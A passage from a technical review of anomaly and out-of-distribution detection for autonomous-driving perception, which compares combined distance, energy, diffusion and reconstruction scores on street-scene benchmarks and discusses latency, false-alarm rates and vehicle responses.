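| ConvNeXt-T | StreetHazards | 15.8% | 20.3% | 26.6% | 25.2% | 18.7% | 13.9% |
| MiT-B2 | RoadAnomaly | 69.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% | 27.7% | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| MiT-B2 | StreetHazards | 16.1% | 37.3% | 37.4% | 25.3% | 20.4% | 16.8% |
| ViT-S | RoadAnomaly | 56.4% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 34.5% | 19.8% | 18.2% |
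| ViT-S | StreetHazards | 18.2% | 45.7% | 43.9% | 28.9% | 18.4% | 15.7% |

The sum beats both of its parts in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The distance alone does better on two, the AP of ViT-S on StreetHazards and the FPR95 of ConvNeXt-T on RoadAnomaly. Galesso and colleagues write that the sum is better for every benchmark, encoder and metric, but their table shows these two exceptions. On average, the sum raises AP by 2.8 points and lowers FPR95 by 3.9 points compared with the better part.

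Adding the two scores raises AP most when they are about equally good. In the four cases where their APs differ by less than five points, the sum gains between 5.0 and 6.3 points over the better score. In the other four, where the gap is more than eight points, it gains at most 1.2 points and in one case loses 1.8. This is probably because the sum weights both scores equally, and a much weaker score contributes mostly errors. Giving the weaker score less weight might work better, but choosing that weight would require labelled unknown objects.

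FPR95 can improve even when AP does not. With ViT-S on StreetHazards, the sum lowers FPR95 from 18.4% to 15.7%. In an image of 1280 by 720 ordinary pixels, this removes about 25,000 false alarms and leaves about 145,000. In the example images, most of the improvement comes from removing false alarms. The energy score tends to flag class borders, distant objects and unusual ground textures, where the distance is often low.

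With the larger ViT-B encoder, adding the energy score doesn't improve results on RoadAnomaly. The distance alone has an AP of 85.8% and an FPR95 of 8.3%, compared with 85.6% and 9.8% for the sum. Differences this small may be due to chance. In their later paper on DOoD, Galesso and colleagues recomputed the sum's results on ten random subsets, each with 90% of the images. The standard deviation was 0.9 points for AP and 1.7 points for FPR95. These subsets share most of their images, so the spread understates the uncertainty from having only 60 images. For a simple average, the standard error would be three times as large. Part of this uncertainty cancels when two scores are compared on the same images, but a gain of 0.3 points in AP is still weak evidence.

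### A bad partner makes the distance worse

Galesso and colleagues also tried other output scores as partners. The table gives AP on RoadAnomaly.

| Partner | ConvNeXt-T, partner alone | ConvNeXt-T, with distance | ViT-S, partner alone | ViT-S, with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.9% | – | 79.5% |
| Softmax confidence | 23.5% | 29.5% | 35.2% | 63.2% |
| Softmax entropy | 28.3% | 34.3% | 45.1% | 70.4% |
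| Largest logit | 39.3% | 43.5% | 51.6% | 78.3% |
| Energy | 40.0% | 44.0% | 56.4% | 79.4% |

Adding softmax confidence to the ViT-S distance lowers AP by 16 points, probably because softmax confidence is low at ordinary class borders. After scaling, those pixels have almost the highest possible uncertainty, so the sum ranks many of them above real unknown objects. The combination is still much better than softmax confidence alone, so a paper that compared it only with that baseline would report a large improvement.

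The ConvNeXt-T distance plus energy scores 46.7% in the main comparison but 44.0% in another experiment in this paper, so differences of two or three points between its experiments may mean little.

### Why energy is not quite a generative partner

One can read the sum of the exponentiated logits as an unnormalised density for the image, as DenseHybrid does. But ordinary classification training does not fit that density to the data. The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if the network adds any number $g(x)$ to all the logits for an image $x$. The logarithm of the supposed density changes by exactly that number:

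$$\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)+g(x)} = g(x) + \log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

For example, logits of (5, 1) and (15, 11) both give the first class a probability of 98.2%, so the training loss is the same, but the second pair implies a density about 22,000 times as high. The loss therefore doesn't train the network to match the density to how common the image is. The energy score often works anyway, because trained networks tend to respond more strongly to familiar inputs.

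In the distance experiment's networks, this density was not trained as it is in DenseHybrid. The results show what an output score adds to a distance, but they provide little evidence about what a separately trained generative model would add.

Adding class logits and a fitted decision rule to PixOOD's distance score produced a larger gain than any in the energy experiment, but the logits again come from a classifier that uses the same features as the distance score.

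### A diffusion model in place of the distance

DOoD's diffusion model is closer to the kind of generative model that could be combined with a distance, because it learns the distribution of the features. However, Galesso and colleagues used it to replace the distance. Both detectors in the table below include the energy score, and neither was trained on outliers. The Fishyscapes figures are from validation images.

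| Test set | Distance plus energy, AP | Distance plus energy, FPR95 | DOoD, AP | DOoD, FPR95 | Same encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly, Segmenter-B | 85.6% | 9.8% | 89.1% | 8.8% | Yes |
| RoadAnomaly, SETR-L | 85.9% | 13.8% | 88.6% | 13.1% | Yes |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.9% | 11.4% | 90.8% | 8.4% | Yes |
| Fishyscapes Static | 63.1% | 19.3% | 79.3% | 6.5% | Not stated |
| WD-Pascal (adverse conditions) | 68.6% | 12.1% | 81.6% | 6.8% | Not stated |
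| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 66.2% | 27.8% | 64.4% | 27.7% | Not stated |
| RoadObstacle21 | 72.7% | 1.4% | 64.3% | 2.6% | No |

With matching encoders, DOoD's AP is 1.9 to 3.5 points higher than the distance detector's. The difference is larger on Fishyscapes Static and in adverse conditions. On RoadObstacle21, DOoD scores 8.4 points lower, even though its encoder, SETR-L, is larger than the distance detector's. DOoD's coarse feature grid cannot fully explain this lower score, because the distance detector also works on coarse patches.

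DOoD is also reported to have the best average AP rank across the benchmarks. Most of the competing detectors have no result on at least one test set, so the average ranks are not all based on the same tests. The ranking excludes detectors trained with outlier exposure, though the table includes them.

Unlike most combined detectors, DOoD has separate results for its parts. On RoadAnomaly, these can be compared with the distance figures from the earlier paper, which used the same type of encoder, a ViT-B trained with Segmenter.

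| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 63.5% | 33.3% |
| Distance | 85.8% | 8.3% |
| Distance plus energy | 85.6% | 9.8% |
| Diffusion | 87.1% | 9.0% |
| Diffusion plus energy | 89.1% | 8.8% |

The diffusion model alone is only 1.3 points better in AP than the distance alone, and its FPR95 is slightly worse. More than half of DOoD's 3.5-point lead therefore arises because adding energy improves the diffusion score but not the distance. This may be because the earlier detector scales the scores by their extremes, while DOoD uses their means and standard deviations. The two papers may also have used different trained copies of the network.

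The energy score helps the diffusion model much more on ADE-OoD, a set of 111 indoor and outdoor images with 150 known classes. The diffusion score alone has an AP of 48.6% and the energy score 45.9%, while averaging the two scores raises AP to 63.0%. This gain of 14.4 points fits the pattern from the distance experiment, since the two scores are again almost equally good. ADE-OoD is not a driving dataset, but the result suggests a second score could help more when the known classes are more varied than the 19 in Cityscapes.

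The obvious next experiment is to add the distance to the diffusion score. Galesso and colleagues ran both on the same test sets but don't report combining them. If the two scores mostly measure the same density, as the theory suggests, the gain would be small. But the scores rank in opposite order on RoadAnomaly and RoadObstacle21, so the combination is still worth testing.

### DaCUP and SynBoost

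DaCUP, which Vojíř and Matas published in 2023, is the driving detector that most clearly joins a distance to generative components. According to Shoeb and colleagues, it extends JSRNet, the detector that reconstructs the road's appearance, in several ways:

- An embedding bottleneck, a narrow layer that the reconstruction has to pass through, helps it represent different kinds of road surface and make better use of the training data.
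- A score based on distances between embeddings provides a second sign of an anomaly.
- An inpainting module tries to rebuild suspicious regions from their surroundings. If it succeeds, the region is probably ordinary road and the detector treats the alarm as false.
- A coupling module combines these signals into the final score.

The inpainting step works like a rule that requires two detectors to agree. It can remove a false alarm over a road marking, but it cannot recover a crate that the other components missed. It might also remove a correct alarm if the object's texture matches the road's, as with a flat grey board on asphalt.

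SynBoost adds uncertainty estimates to image re-synthesis. It does not measure distance to training features, so its results show only whether these estimates improve a generative detector. The table compares each detector with its simpler predecessor.

| Detector | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP | LostAndFound-NoKnown FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown F1 |
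|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSRNet | 28.1% | 28.9% | 11.0% | 74.2% | 6.6% | 36.0% |
| DaCUP | 81.5% | 1.1% | 46.0% | 81.4% | 7.4% | 51.1% |
| Image re-synthesis | 37.7% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 57.1% | 8.8% | 19.2% |
| SynBoost | 71.3% | 3.2% | 37.6% | – | – | – |

DaCUP's AP is 53 points above JSRNet's on RoadObstacle21 and 7 points above it on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where its FPR95 is slightly worse. These figures do not show how much the distance contributed. JSRNet's AP is 46 points lower on the varied roads of RoadObstacle21 than on the familiar roads of LostAndFound-NoKnown, while DaCUP's does not drop. The bottleneck addresses this weakness, so it could account for most of the gain without the distance. Testing DaCUP with only the distance removed would show how much the distance adds, but the benchmark lists only the complete detector.

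SynBoost's 34-point gain over plain re-synthesis is just as hard to divide among its components, because the benchmark does not include the uncertainty estimates by themselves. Shoeb and colleagues also list SynBoost as a detector without outlier exposure, but its comparison network, unlike a plain distance score, is trained on artificial errors that stand in for anomalies.

DaCUP and JSRNet rely on another component to find the road first. This suits both benchmarks in the table, which score only the road area, but the results are a poor guide to performance on whole images. JSRNet's AP is 94.4% on RoadAnomaly and 33.6% on the larger RoadAnomaly21, where unknown objects can be anywhere in the image.

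### When one component controls another

Some recent detectors use one component to control where or how another works. LR combines a likelihood ratio with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a foundation model that outlines whole objects, and trains with outliers. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, LR has the highest component-level F1 on both benchmarks (78.4% on RoadObstacle21 and 72.6% on LostAndFound-NoKnown), but its FPR95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown is 100%.

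This probably happens because SAM outlines only what a prompt points to. If no prompt lands on an object, the object gets no mask and its score is no higher than the background's. Once more than 5% of unknown pixels are in such objects, the only threshold that catches 95% of all unknown pixels flags the whole image. LR draws very accurate outlines around the objects it finds, but lowering the threshold cannot recover the ones its prompts missed. A distance score computed over the whole image could be a useful backup for such a detector, although the survey contains no test of that combination.

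ATTA combines a detector for domain shift with one for unknown objects. It uses simple image features to judge whether the whole scene comes from a new environment, adapts the network if it does, and then scores individual pixels. Adapting before scoring addresses the false alarms that distance scores raise under domain shift. On RoadObstacle21, ATTA with outlier exposure has an AP of 76.3% and an FPR95 of 2.8%. DenseHybrid, which also trains with outliers but has no adaptation step, reaches 87.1% and 0.2%. The two detectors differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether adaptation helps, and the survey does not list ATTA's underlying detector without adaptation.

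### A generator that works only during training

A generative model can also help a distance score by supplying training examples. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, trained an image classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator that produces artificial images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Here the generator also learns to produce images that the classifier finds ambiguous. For a real image $x$ with label $y$, random noise $n$ and $K$ classes, the classifier minimises

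$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(q(x), y\big) + \text{KL}\big[\,q(G(n)) \,\big\|\, \tfrac{1}{K}\,\big]$$

where $q$ is the list of class probabilities and $G$ is the generator. The first term, the cross-entropy, rewards correct labels on real images. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises any preference between the classes on a generated image. This is outlier exposure with generated outliers in place of collected ones.

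After training, the detector no longer needs the GAN. It computes the mean logits for each class and compares a new image's logits with the mean for its predicted class. Nitsch and colleagues tried both cosine similarity and the Mahalanobis distance, which they converted into a probability with the chi-squared distribution.

The familiar data were cropped images of road users and other objects from KITTI (four classes) and nuScenes (ten classes), and the unfamiliar data were the ImageNet test images. Training each classifier with and without the generator isolates the generator's contribution. The table gives AP first with unfamiliar images as the class to find, as in the other driving results, and then with familiar images as that class.

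| Score | Class to find | KITTI, no generator | KITTI, generator | nuScenes, no generator | nuScenes, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Unfamiliar | 86.4% | 94.7% | 81.7% | 90.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Unfamiliar | 65.2% | 60.7% | 64.4% | 63.7% |
| Cosine similarity | Unfamiliar | 80.1% | 90.3% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| Softmax confidence | Familiar | 62.1% | 79.0% | 64.5% | 75.0% |
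| Mahalanobis distance | Familiar | 76.1% | 76.4% | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| Cosine similarity | Familiar | 81.3% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 91.5% |

The generator improves the detection of unfamiliar images by 5 to 10 points with cosine similarity, but brings no useful improvement with the Mahalanobis distance. Nitsch and colleagues suspect that better covariance estimates would raise the Mahalanobis score.

They conclude that the generator with cosine similarity is the best combination, based mainly on the AP for familiar images. Softmax confidence with the same generator is better at finding unfamiliar images on both datasets. They suggest this is because some ImageNet photographs show cars and other known classes, and a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. That is plausible, but the ImageNet test set has no public labels to check it against. The case for adding the distance is therefore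 weaker than they suggest for a system that should raise an alarm on unknown objects.

The test is also easier than finding an unknown object on a road. ImageNet photographs differ from crops from a driving camera in framing, resolution and background, so a detector can succeed by recognising those differences alone. Nitsch and colleagues show one example that is more relevant, a horse-drawn carriage from Vienna. The network labelled it as a car. The detector based on softmax confidence accepted it as familiar and the one based on cosine similarity flagged it, though a single image cannot show how often this happens.

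### Distance with a deep ensemble

None of the studies described here tests a distance score combined with a deep ensemble on driving data. Shoeb and colleagues list a deep ensemble only on its own. Nitsch and colleagues compared their distances with Monte Carlo dropout (100 passes through the network) but did not combine the two. Huang and colleagues measured dropout and the Mahalanobis distance separately in the KITTI tests with inserted objects.

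None of the 2025 and 2026 papers discussed here fills the gap or reports combining a distance with a separately trained generative model on driving data. The closest recent pairing is PixOOD's distance and logits.

A fair experiment with an ensemble of five networks would add one comparison to the usual ones. It would compare distance plus the ensemble's disagreement with distance plus the energy score of a single member, which takes almost no extra computation once that network has run. If the two combinations perform equally well, the other four networks add computation without improving detection.

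### READ: distance and reconstruction on small photographs

The most direct measurement of a distance with a reconstruction model comes from Jiang, Ge and colleagues, in *READ*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on the same familiar photographs as a classifier. The detector runs both the original and the rebuilt image through the classifier. If $z$ and $\hat z$ are their features, $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix that all classes share, the basic score is

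$$s = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + (z-\hat z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat z)$$

The first part is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, and the second measures how much reconstruction changed the image's features. Both parts use the same features and matrix, so they need no extra scaling. A second version of READ retrains the classifier and uses Euclidean distances. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Jiang and colleagues averaged this share over nine sets of unfamiliar images.

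| Version | Distance alone | Reconstruction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier, Mahalanobis | 46.3% | 55.3% | 37.6% |
| Retrained classifier, Euclidean | 13.7% | 78.7% | 12.4% |

As in the driving experiments, the combination helps most when its two parts are about equally good. With the retrained classifier, the distance already works well alone, and adding reconstruction removes only 1.3 points. Retraining the classifier helped far more than adding the autoencoder to the original.

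Reconstruction error often misses unfamiliar images that are simple, because the autoencoder rebuilds them well. Jiang and colleagues compare each image's compressed size with the sizes of the training images. They halve the reconstruction error if the size falls within the middle 90% and otherwise leave it unchanged. This lowered the first version's 37.6% to 33.3%. Adding small perturbations to the input, a separate technique that raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, lowered it to 28.5%.

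READ's average hides its failures on the hardest images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, READ wrongly accepted 9.4% of resized room and building photographs as familiar, compared with 34.1% for an established Mahalanobis detector. But it accepted 76.5% of CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like those in CIFAR-10, compared with 71.8% for the Mahalanobis detector. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, READ also did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10, house numbers and photographs of places. These harder cases may be a better guide to driving, because an image of an unknown animal on an ordinary road shares its camera, lighting and background with the training data.

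### Fifteen scores from one network

Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, combined three different kinds of detector: the Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares the density of training features around a new feature with the density around its neighbours. They applied each detector to five sets of features from the same network. Four sets condense a convolutional layer in different ways, such as by taking the average or maximum, and the fifth joins several layers. A small neural network learned to merge the 15 scores.

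The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over six network architectures, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The first row uses the best single score for each architecture.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score, standard features | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Three scores, standard features | 94.2% | 88.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, five sets of features | 96.3% | 88.3% |
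| Three scores, five sets of features | 98.3% | 89.4% |

Combining three different scores on the same features improved results by half a point or less. On house numbers, using one kind of score on five sets of features helped more, and combining all the scores and feature sets helped the most. This fits the argument that a second detector needs information the first one lacks. A Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers did about as well as the full combination on house numbers, averaging 98.2%, but it was less consistent and reached only 80.7% on CIFAR-100.

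On CIFAR-100, which is closer to the familiar data, even combining all 15 scores gained only one point. Walkowiak and colleagues trained the merging network on 20% of the familiar and unfamiliar test images and tested it on the rest, so the training and test sets contained the same kind of unfamiliar images. They acknowledge that detection gets worse when the unfamiliar images come from a different source.

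### What else changes between detectors

Benchmark tables often compare a combined detector with detectors that also differ from it in other ways. Three of these differences can easily affect the results more than combining scores does.

Changing the encoder raised the nearest-neighbour distance's AP on RoadAnomaly from 28% to 79%, while adding energy never changed it by more than six points. Changing the network can also improve results on one test set and worsen them on another. Shoeb and colleagues rebuilt Maximized Entropy, a detector trained to make uncertain predictions for pasted outliers, on a DINOv2 encoder without the original's post-processing. AP fell from 85.1% to 81.5% on RoadObstacle21 but rose from 77.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

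**Outlier exposure.** Galesso and colleagues raised the AP of the sum of distance and energy from 62.2% to 69.8% on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test images by using a network trained with outliers. FPR95 fell from 8.9% to 7.5%. The 7.6-point gain in AP is larger than any the sum achieved over the better of its two scores. Outlier exposure also raised the AP of RbA, which uses a single score, from 87.9% to 95.1% on RoadObstacle21.

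Galesso and colleagues chose the distance's settings on their test sets, so the table comparing energy, distance and their sum probably favours the distance over the energy score, which has almost nothing to tune. The effect on the sum is less clear, because they chose the settings for the distance alone. For DOoD, they kept the same experimental settings on every benchmark. Jiang and colleagues chose READ's perturbation strength using noise and altered training photographs. A driving team could do the same, because this method needs no real unknown objects.

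## Running and testing a combined detector in a vehicle

A detector in a moving vehicle has to process images as fast as the cameras record them. The test van in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a Ford E-Transit, has three forward-facing cameras that each record 10 images per second at 1920 by 1080 pixels. A detector in this van would have 100 milliseconds to process each set of three images, in which the van travels 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. It would also share the hardware with the rest of the driving software.

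### Time and memory

Galesso and colleagues compared the cost of three detectors on RoadAnomaly with an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card.

| Detector | Graphics memory | AP on RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Distance plus energy, Segmenter-B | 4.58 GB | 85.6% |
| RbA | 1.30 GB | 78.5% |
| DOoD, 5 noise steps | 1.87 GB | 86.1% |
| DOoD, 10 noise steps | 1.87 GB | 87.9% |
| DOoD, 25 noise steps | 1.87 GB | 89.1% |

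RbA needed the least computation because it takes little more than one pass through Mask2Former. DOoD with 25 noise steps took longer than distance plus energy. Reducing the steps to five made it about as fast as distance plus energy but lowered AP by three points.

A rough count of multiplications gives the same order for the two feature-based detectors. Comparing one patch with 100,000 stored features of 768 numbers each takes about 77 million multiplications. DOoD's denoising network has 12 blocks with two layers each, so one noise step takes about $24 \times 768^2 \approx 14$ million, ignoring the skip connections. Five steps take about 71 million and 25 take about 354 million. DOoD can process all its steps in parallel, whereas a diffusion detector that reconstructs its input has to run them one after another.

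The distance detector's high memory use may come partly from its implementation. An image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 3,600 patches, and a program that holds all their distances at once stores 360 million numbers, or 1.4 GB. Processing the patches in smaller groups gives the same result with less memory.

Calculation time is harder to reduce. The van's three images have about 24,300 patches in total, and searching 100,000 features for each patch takes about 3.7 trillion operations, counting additions. A processor that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would need about 370 milliseconds, nearly four times the available time. Storing 20,000 features instead would reduce this to 75 milliseconds, but it lowers AP. Halving the width and height of the images would reduce it to 93 milliseconds, but it makes small obstacles even harder to find.

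If one pass through a network takes 30 milliseconds, a deep ensemble of five takes 150 milliseconds on the same processor, and any distance search adds to that. Monte Carlo dropout does not avoid the delay, since it took 19.7 seconds per image in the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark.

*SCOPED* describes a diffusion score that takes less computation. In the simplest case, the score needs one forward pass and one Jacobian–vector product, which measures how the network's output changes when the input moves in one direction. The paper's tests cover image benchmarks and robot control, so the score's accuracy on street-scene features is unknown.

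The compute needed for a second score also depends on where its features come from. A distance score and a diffusion score can use features from the same encoder pass. Using a second encoder would make their errors less alike, but it requires another full pass for every image.

The detector must meet the time limit on every frame, not only on average. The cascade described earlier averages 35 milliseconds but takes 510 milliseconds when it runs image re-synthesis. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres in that time. The frames that go through re-synthesis are also the most likely to contain an obstacle.

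### From frames to alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that looks low on a benchmark can be far too high for driving. At 10 frames per second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour, so a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of frames produces 36 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one every 10 hours would require a rate of about 0.0003%. Checking that rate takes hundreds of thousands of ordinary frames, and they must come from far more driving than that number of frames would normally take to record, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

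Raising an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors in different frames were independent. A patch of wet asphalt that looks strange in one frame usually still looks strange a tenth of a second later. With independent errors, three wrongly flagged frames in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. If each wrongly flagged frame instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 36 flagged frames per hour form about 3.6 separate events, most of which last for three frames or more.

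| Flagged frames required | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, 90% persistence | Extra distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3.6 | 0 m |
| 3 in a row | 0.00004 | 2.9 | 2.8 m |
| 10 in a row | Practically none | 1.4 | 12.5 m |

Even waiting 10 frames removes only about 60% of the false alarms in this example, and it uses up distance the car may need for braking.

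The rule can also suppress correct alarms. If a detector flags a real crate in 80% of frames, and its errors are independent between frames, it flags three given frames in a row only 51% of the time. Requiring three of the last five frames raises the chance of an alarm to 94%, but it also lets more false alarms through. A team should choose between such rules by replaying whole recorded drives, since shuffled single images do not show how long errors last.

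### What the car does with an alarm

Most alarms will be false even with a good detector, because unknown objects in the car's path are rare. Suppose a car meets one every 100 hours and the detector catches 90% of them. With 2.9 false alarms per hour, only about one alarm in 320 is real. If the car stopped for every alarm, it would make about three needless stops an hour.

The cost of a needless stop depends heavily on the traffic behind. If the following driver brakes in exactly the same way but $\tau$ seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by

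$$\Delta\text{gap} = \Delta v \cdot \tau$$

where $\Delta v$ is the reduction in speed. With a delay of one second, a full stop from 50 km/h uses up 13.9 metres. A car following at 10 metres would hit the one in front. Slowing to 30 km/h uses up only 5.6 metres, so the same driver still has 4.4 metres left.

This is a reason to match the response to the strength of the evidence:

- **Slow down.** At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the braking distance is 16 metres from 50 km/h and 6 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down early therefore makes a later stop much easier, and costs little if the alarm is false.
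- **Leave more room.** The car can pass the flagged region at a greater distance, provided the detector locates the object and the neighbouring space is free. A whole-frame score cannot support this response.
- **Check another sensor.** Radar or LiDAR may show whether something solid is there. A board lying flat on the road may barely register, so a missing echo does not prove that the road is clear.
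- **Stop.** This makes sense when the alarm persists, the region lies in the car's path and another sensor confirms it, or when there is no longer time to check.

A combined detector fits such a scheme well. An alarm from either score could trigger a mild slowdown, while a full stop could require both scores to agree or another sensor to confirm the alarm. Agreement between the scores must not be the only trigger for a stop, because the vehicle would then fail to stop for any object that one of the scores misses.

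Tests have to measure both necessary and unnecessary braking. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, additional training raised one driving model's braking response on recorded scenes from 0 to 0.640, but its unnecessary-braking rate stayed at 1.000. The braking response alone would have been a misleading measure of progress.

### Separating changed conditions from unknown objects

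The car should respond differently to heavy fog and to a crate in the road, so a test needs scenes with only the fog, only the crate, both, and neither.

| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects only | No alarm | Warning about the conditions, no object alarm |
| Unknown object present | Object alarm | Both |

The usual benchmarks provide more data for some parts of this table than for others. A team can fill it by recording ordinary drives in each kind of weather and placing the same test objects on the same roads by day, at night and in rain. Moving a detector to another vehicle also changes the conditions, since a van's cameras may sit higher than a car's. Shoeb and colleagues left RoadAnomaly out of their survey because its camera viewpoint and height above the road differ from those in Cityscapes.

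In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) separate the two problems inside the detector. They first added artificial smog to street scenes and found that PEBAL, a detector trained with outlier exposure, gave high scores to ordinary pixels as well as unknown objects. One existing method for adapting a network to new images made detection worse in familiar conditions, and another lowered the scores of unknown objects along with those of everything else.

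ATTA's first stage uses batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales features with averages and standard deviations stored during training. For each new image, ATTA compares the image's own statistics in layer $l$, $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l(x)$, with the stored ones. It converts the total difference into a probability of domain shift:

$$P(\text{shift}\mid x) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{a + \sum_l \text{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(\mu_l(x),\sigma_l(x))\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_l^{tr},\sigma_l^{tr})\big]}{b}\right)$$

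The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the variation among training images. The layer then uses a mixture of the two averages, and mixes the variances in the same way:

$$\hat\mu_l = P(\text{shift}\mid x)\,\mu_l(x) + \big(1-P(\text{shift}\mid x)\big)\,\mu_l^{tr}$$

Suppose ordinary road averages 0 in some layer and a crate has a value of 4. Fog raises both by 1. If ATTA estimates an 80% probability of shift and the image average is 1, it subtracts 0.8 from every value. The road ends up at 0.2 and the crate at 4.2, so the road looks nearly normal again and the crate is still far from the road.

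The second stage looks for unknown objects. ATTA fits two Gaussian distributions to the pixel scores, one for ordinary pixels and one for outliers, and uses them to convert each score into an outlier probability. It selects pixels whose probability is clearly high or low and briefly retrains the network to be more confident about them. It gives outliers extra weight because they usually cover little of the image. ATTA restores the network's original parameters before the next image so that errors do not build up over a drive.

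Gao and colleagues report consistent improvements across several detectors, with larger gains under severe domain shift. The method still raises three difficulties for a car, which follow from how it works and have not necessarily appeared in tests:

- A large unknown object can look like domain shift. If a crate with a value of 4 fills 30% of an otherwise ordinary image, the average rises to 1.2. Subtracting 80% of this moves the crate to about 3 and the road to about −1, so the crate looks more familiar and the road less so.
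- Most frames contain no unknown object, but the second stage always fits an outlier group. That group might consist of class borders or distant buildings, and retraining could then make the network more confident that they are outliers.
- Retraining takes time. One update costs roughly as much as three ordinary passes through the network, and ATTA repeats the process for every image.

ATTA is also poorly suited to the best distance detectors. The encoders whose features gave the highest AP are vision transformers, which normally use layer normalisation. This computes its statistics from the current input and stores none from training, so ATTA's first stage has nothing to adapt. A team using such an encoder could still test separately for changed conditions and use the result to choose a calibration set instead of changing the network.

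### Inputs altered on purpose

Benchmarks measure miss rates on objects that were not chosen to fool the detector. A low average miss rate gives little protection against an attacker, who can look for an object or marking that the detector misses. The earlier pair of detectors each miss 20% of objects and jointly miss 4%. An attacker trying random variants would need about 17 attempts for an even chance of finding one that both miss, compared with about three for a single detector. An attacker who knows how the detectors work would not have to search at random.

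A second score therefore makes the detector harder to deceive, but not impossible. The added difficulty depends on what the two scores have in common, and even scores from separate encoders are computed from the same camera image. If the vehicle also has a sensor that measures distance directly, a deceptive object would have to look harmless in the camera image and also go undetected by that sensor.

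The combining rule also affects how easily an attacker can make the car stop when nothing is wrong. If an alarm from either detector stops the car, the attacker only has to fool the more sensitive one. If both must agree, causing a false stop is harder but hiding a real object is easier. A graded response limits the damage in both cases.

To test a combined detector properly against attacks, a team has to assume that the attacker knows both scores, the rule for combining them and the threshold. Attacks designed for some other detector are an easier test. Even passing the harder test gives no guarantee against attacks that the testers didn't think of.

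### Elephants and painted walls

All the accuracy figures for combined detectors come from *open-loop* tests, in which the system's output has no effect on the next image. In a *closed-loop* test, the car acts on what it detects, which changes the next image. The two kinds of test can favour different systems. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, a version of the driving model ReCogDrive trained in closed loop had a collision-free rate of 0.534 in an open-loop test, compared with 0.765 for a version trained in open loop. This may be because the closed-loop simulation executes only the first point of each planned path, while the open-loop test scores the whole path.

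*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests seven learned driving models in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. It introduces 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The difference between the two results measures that element's effect.

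None of the models had an OOD monitor, so the study shows what such a monitor would have to handle but not whether one would help. The table gives the share of routes completed successfully by the four strongest learned models and by a rule-based driver that receives exact information from the simulator.

| Driver | Input | Ordinary routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% |
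| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | True simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% of their original values. The rule-based driver's results show that nearly all the altered routes could be completed.

The study attracted press coverage, including *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants* (Prada, 2026), which describes an elephant crossing the street and a playground slide blocking traffic. Prada writes of self-driving cars failing "real-world tests", but the study tested research models in a simulator.

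Animals were not the hardest test for the driving models that Gerstenecker and colleagues studied. A combined measure of driving score and success rate fell by an average of only 7.2% when the models had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD reacted more reliably to upright animals with visible legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs or crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to label the upright animals as pedestrians, which is wrong but makes the car stop. An OOD alarm would help most with the animals that the driving model does not react to.

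The walls were much harder. In each of five cases, a large wall blocked the road. Four of the walls showed a full-size picture of a road, and the fifth was plain brick. All four of the stronger models scored zero, so they also failed at the brick wall, which the pictures cannot explain.

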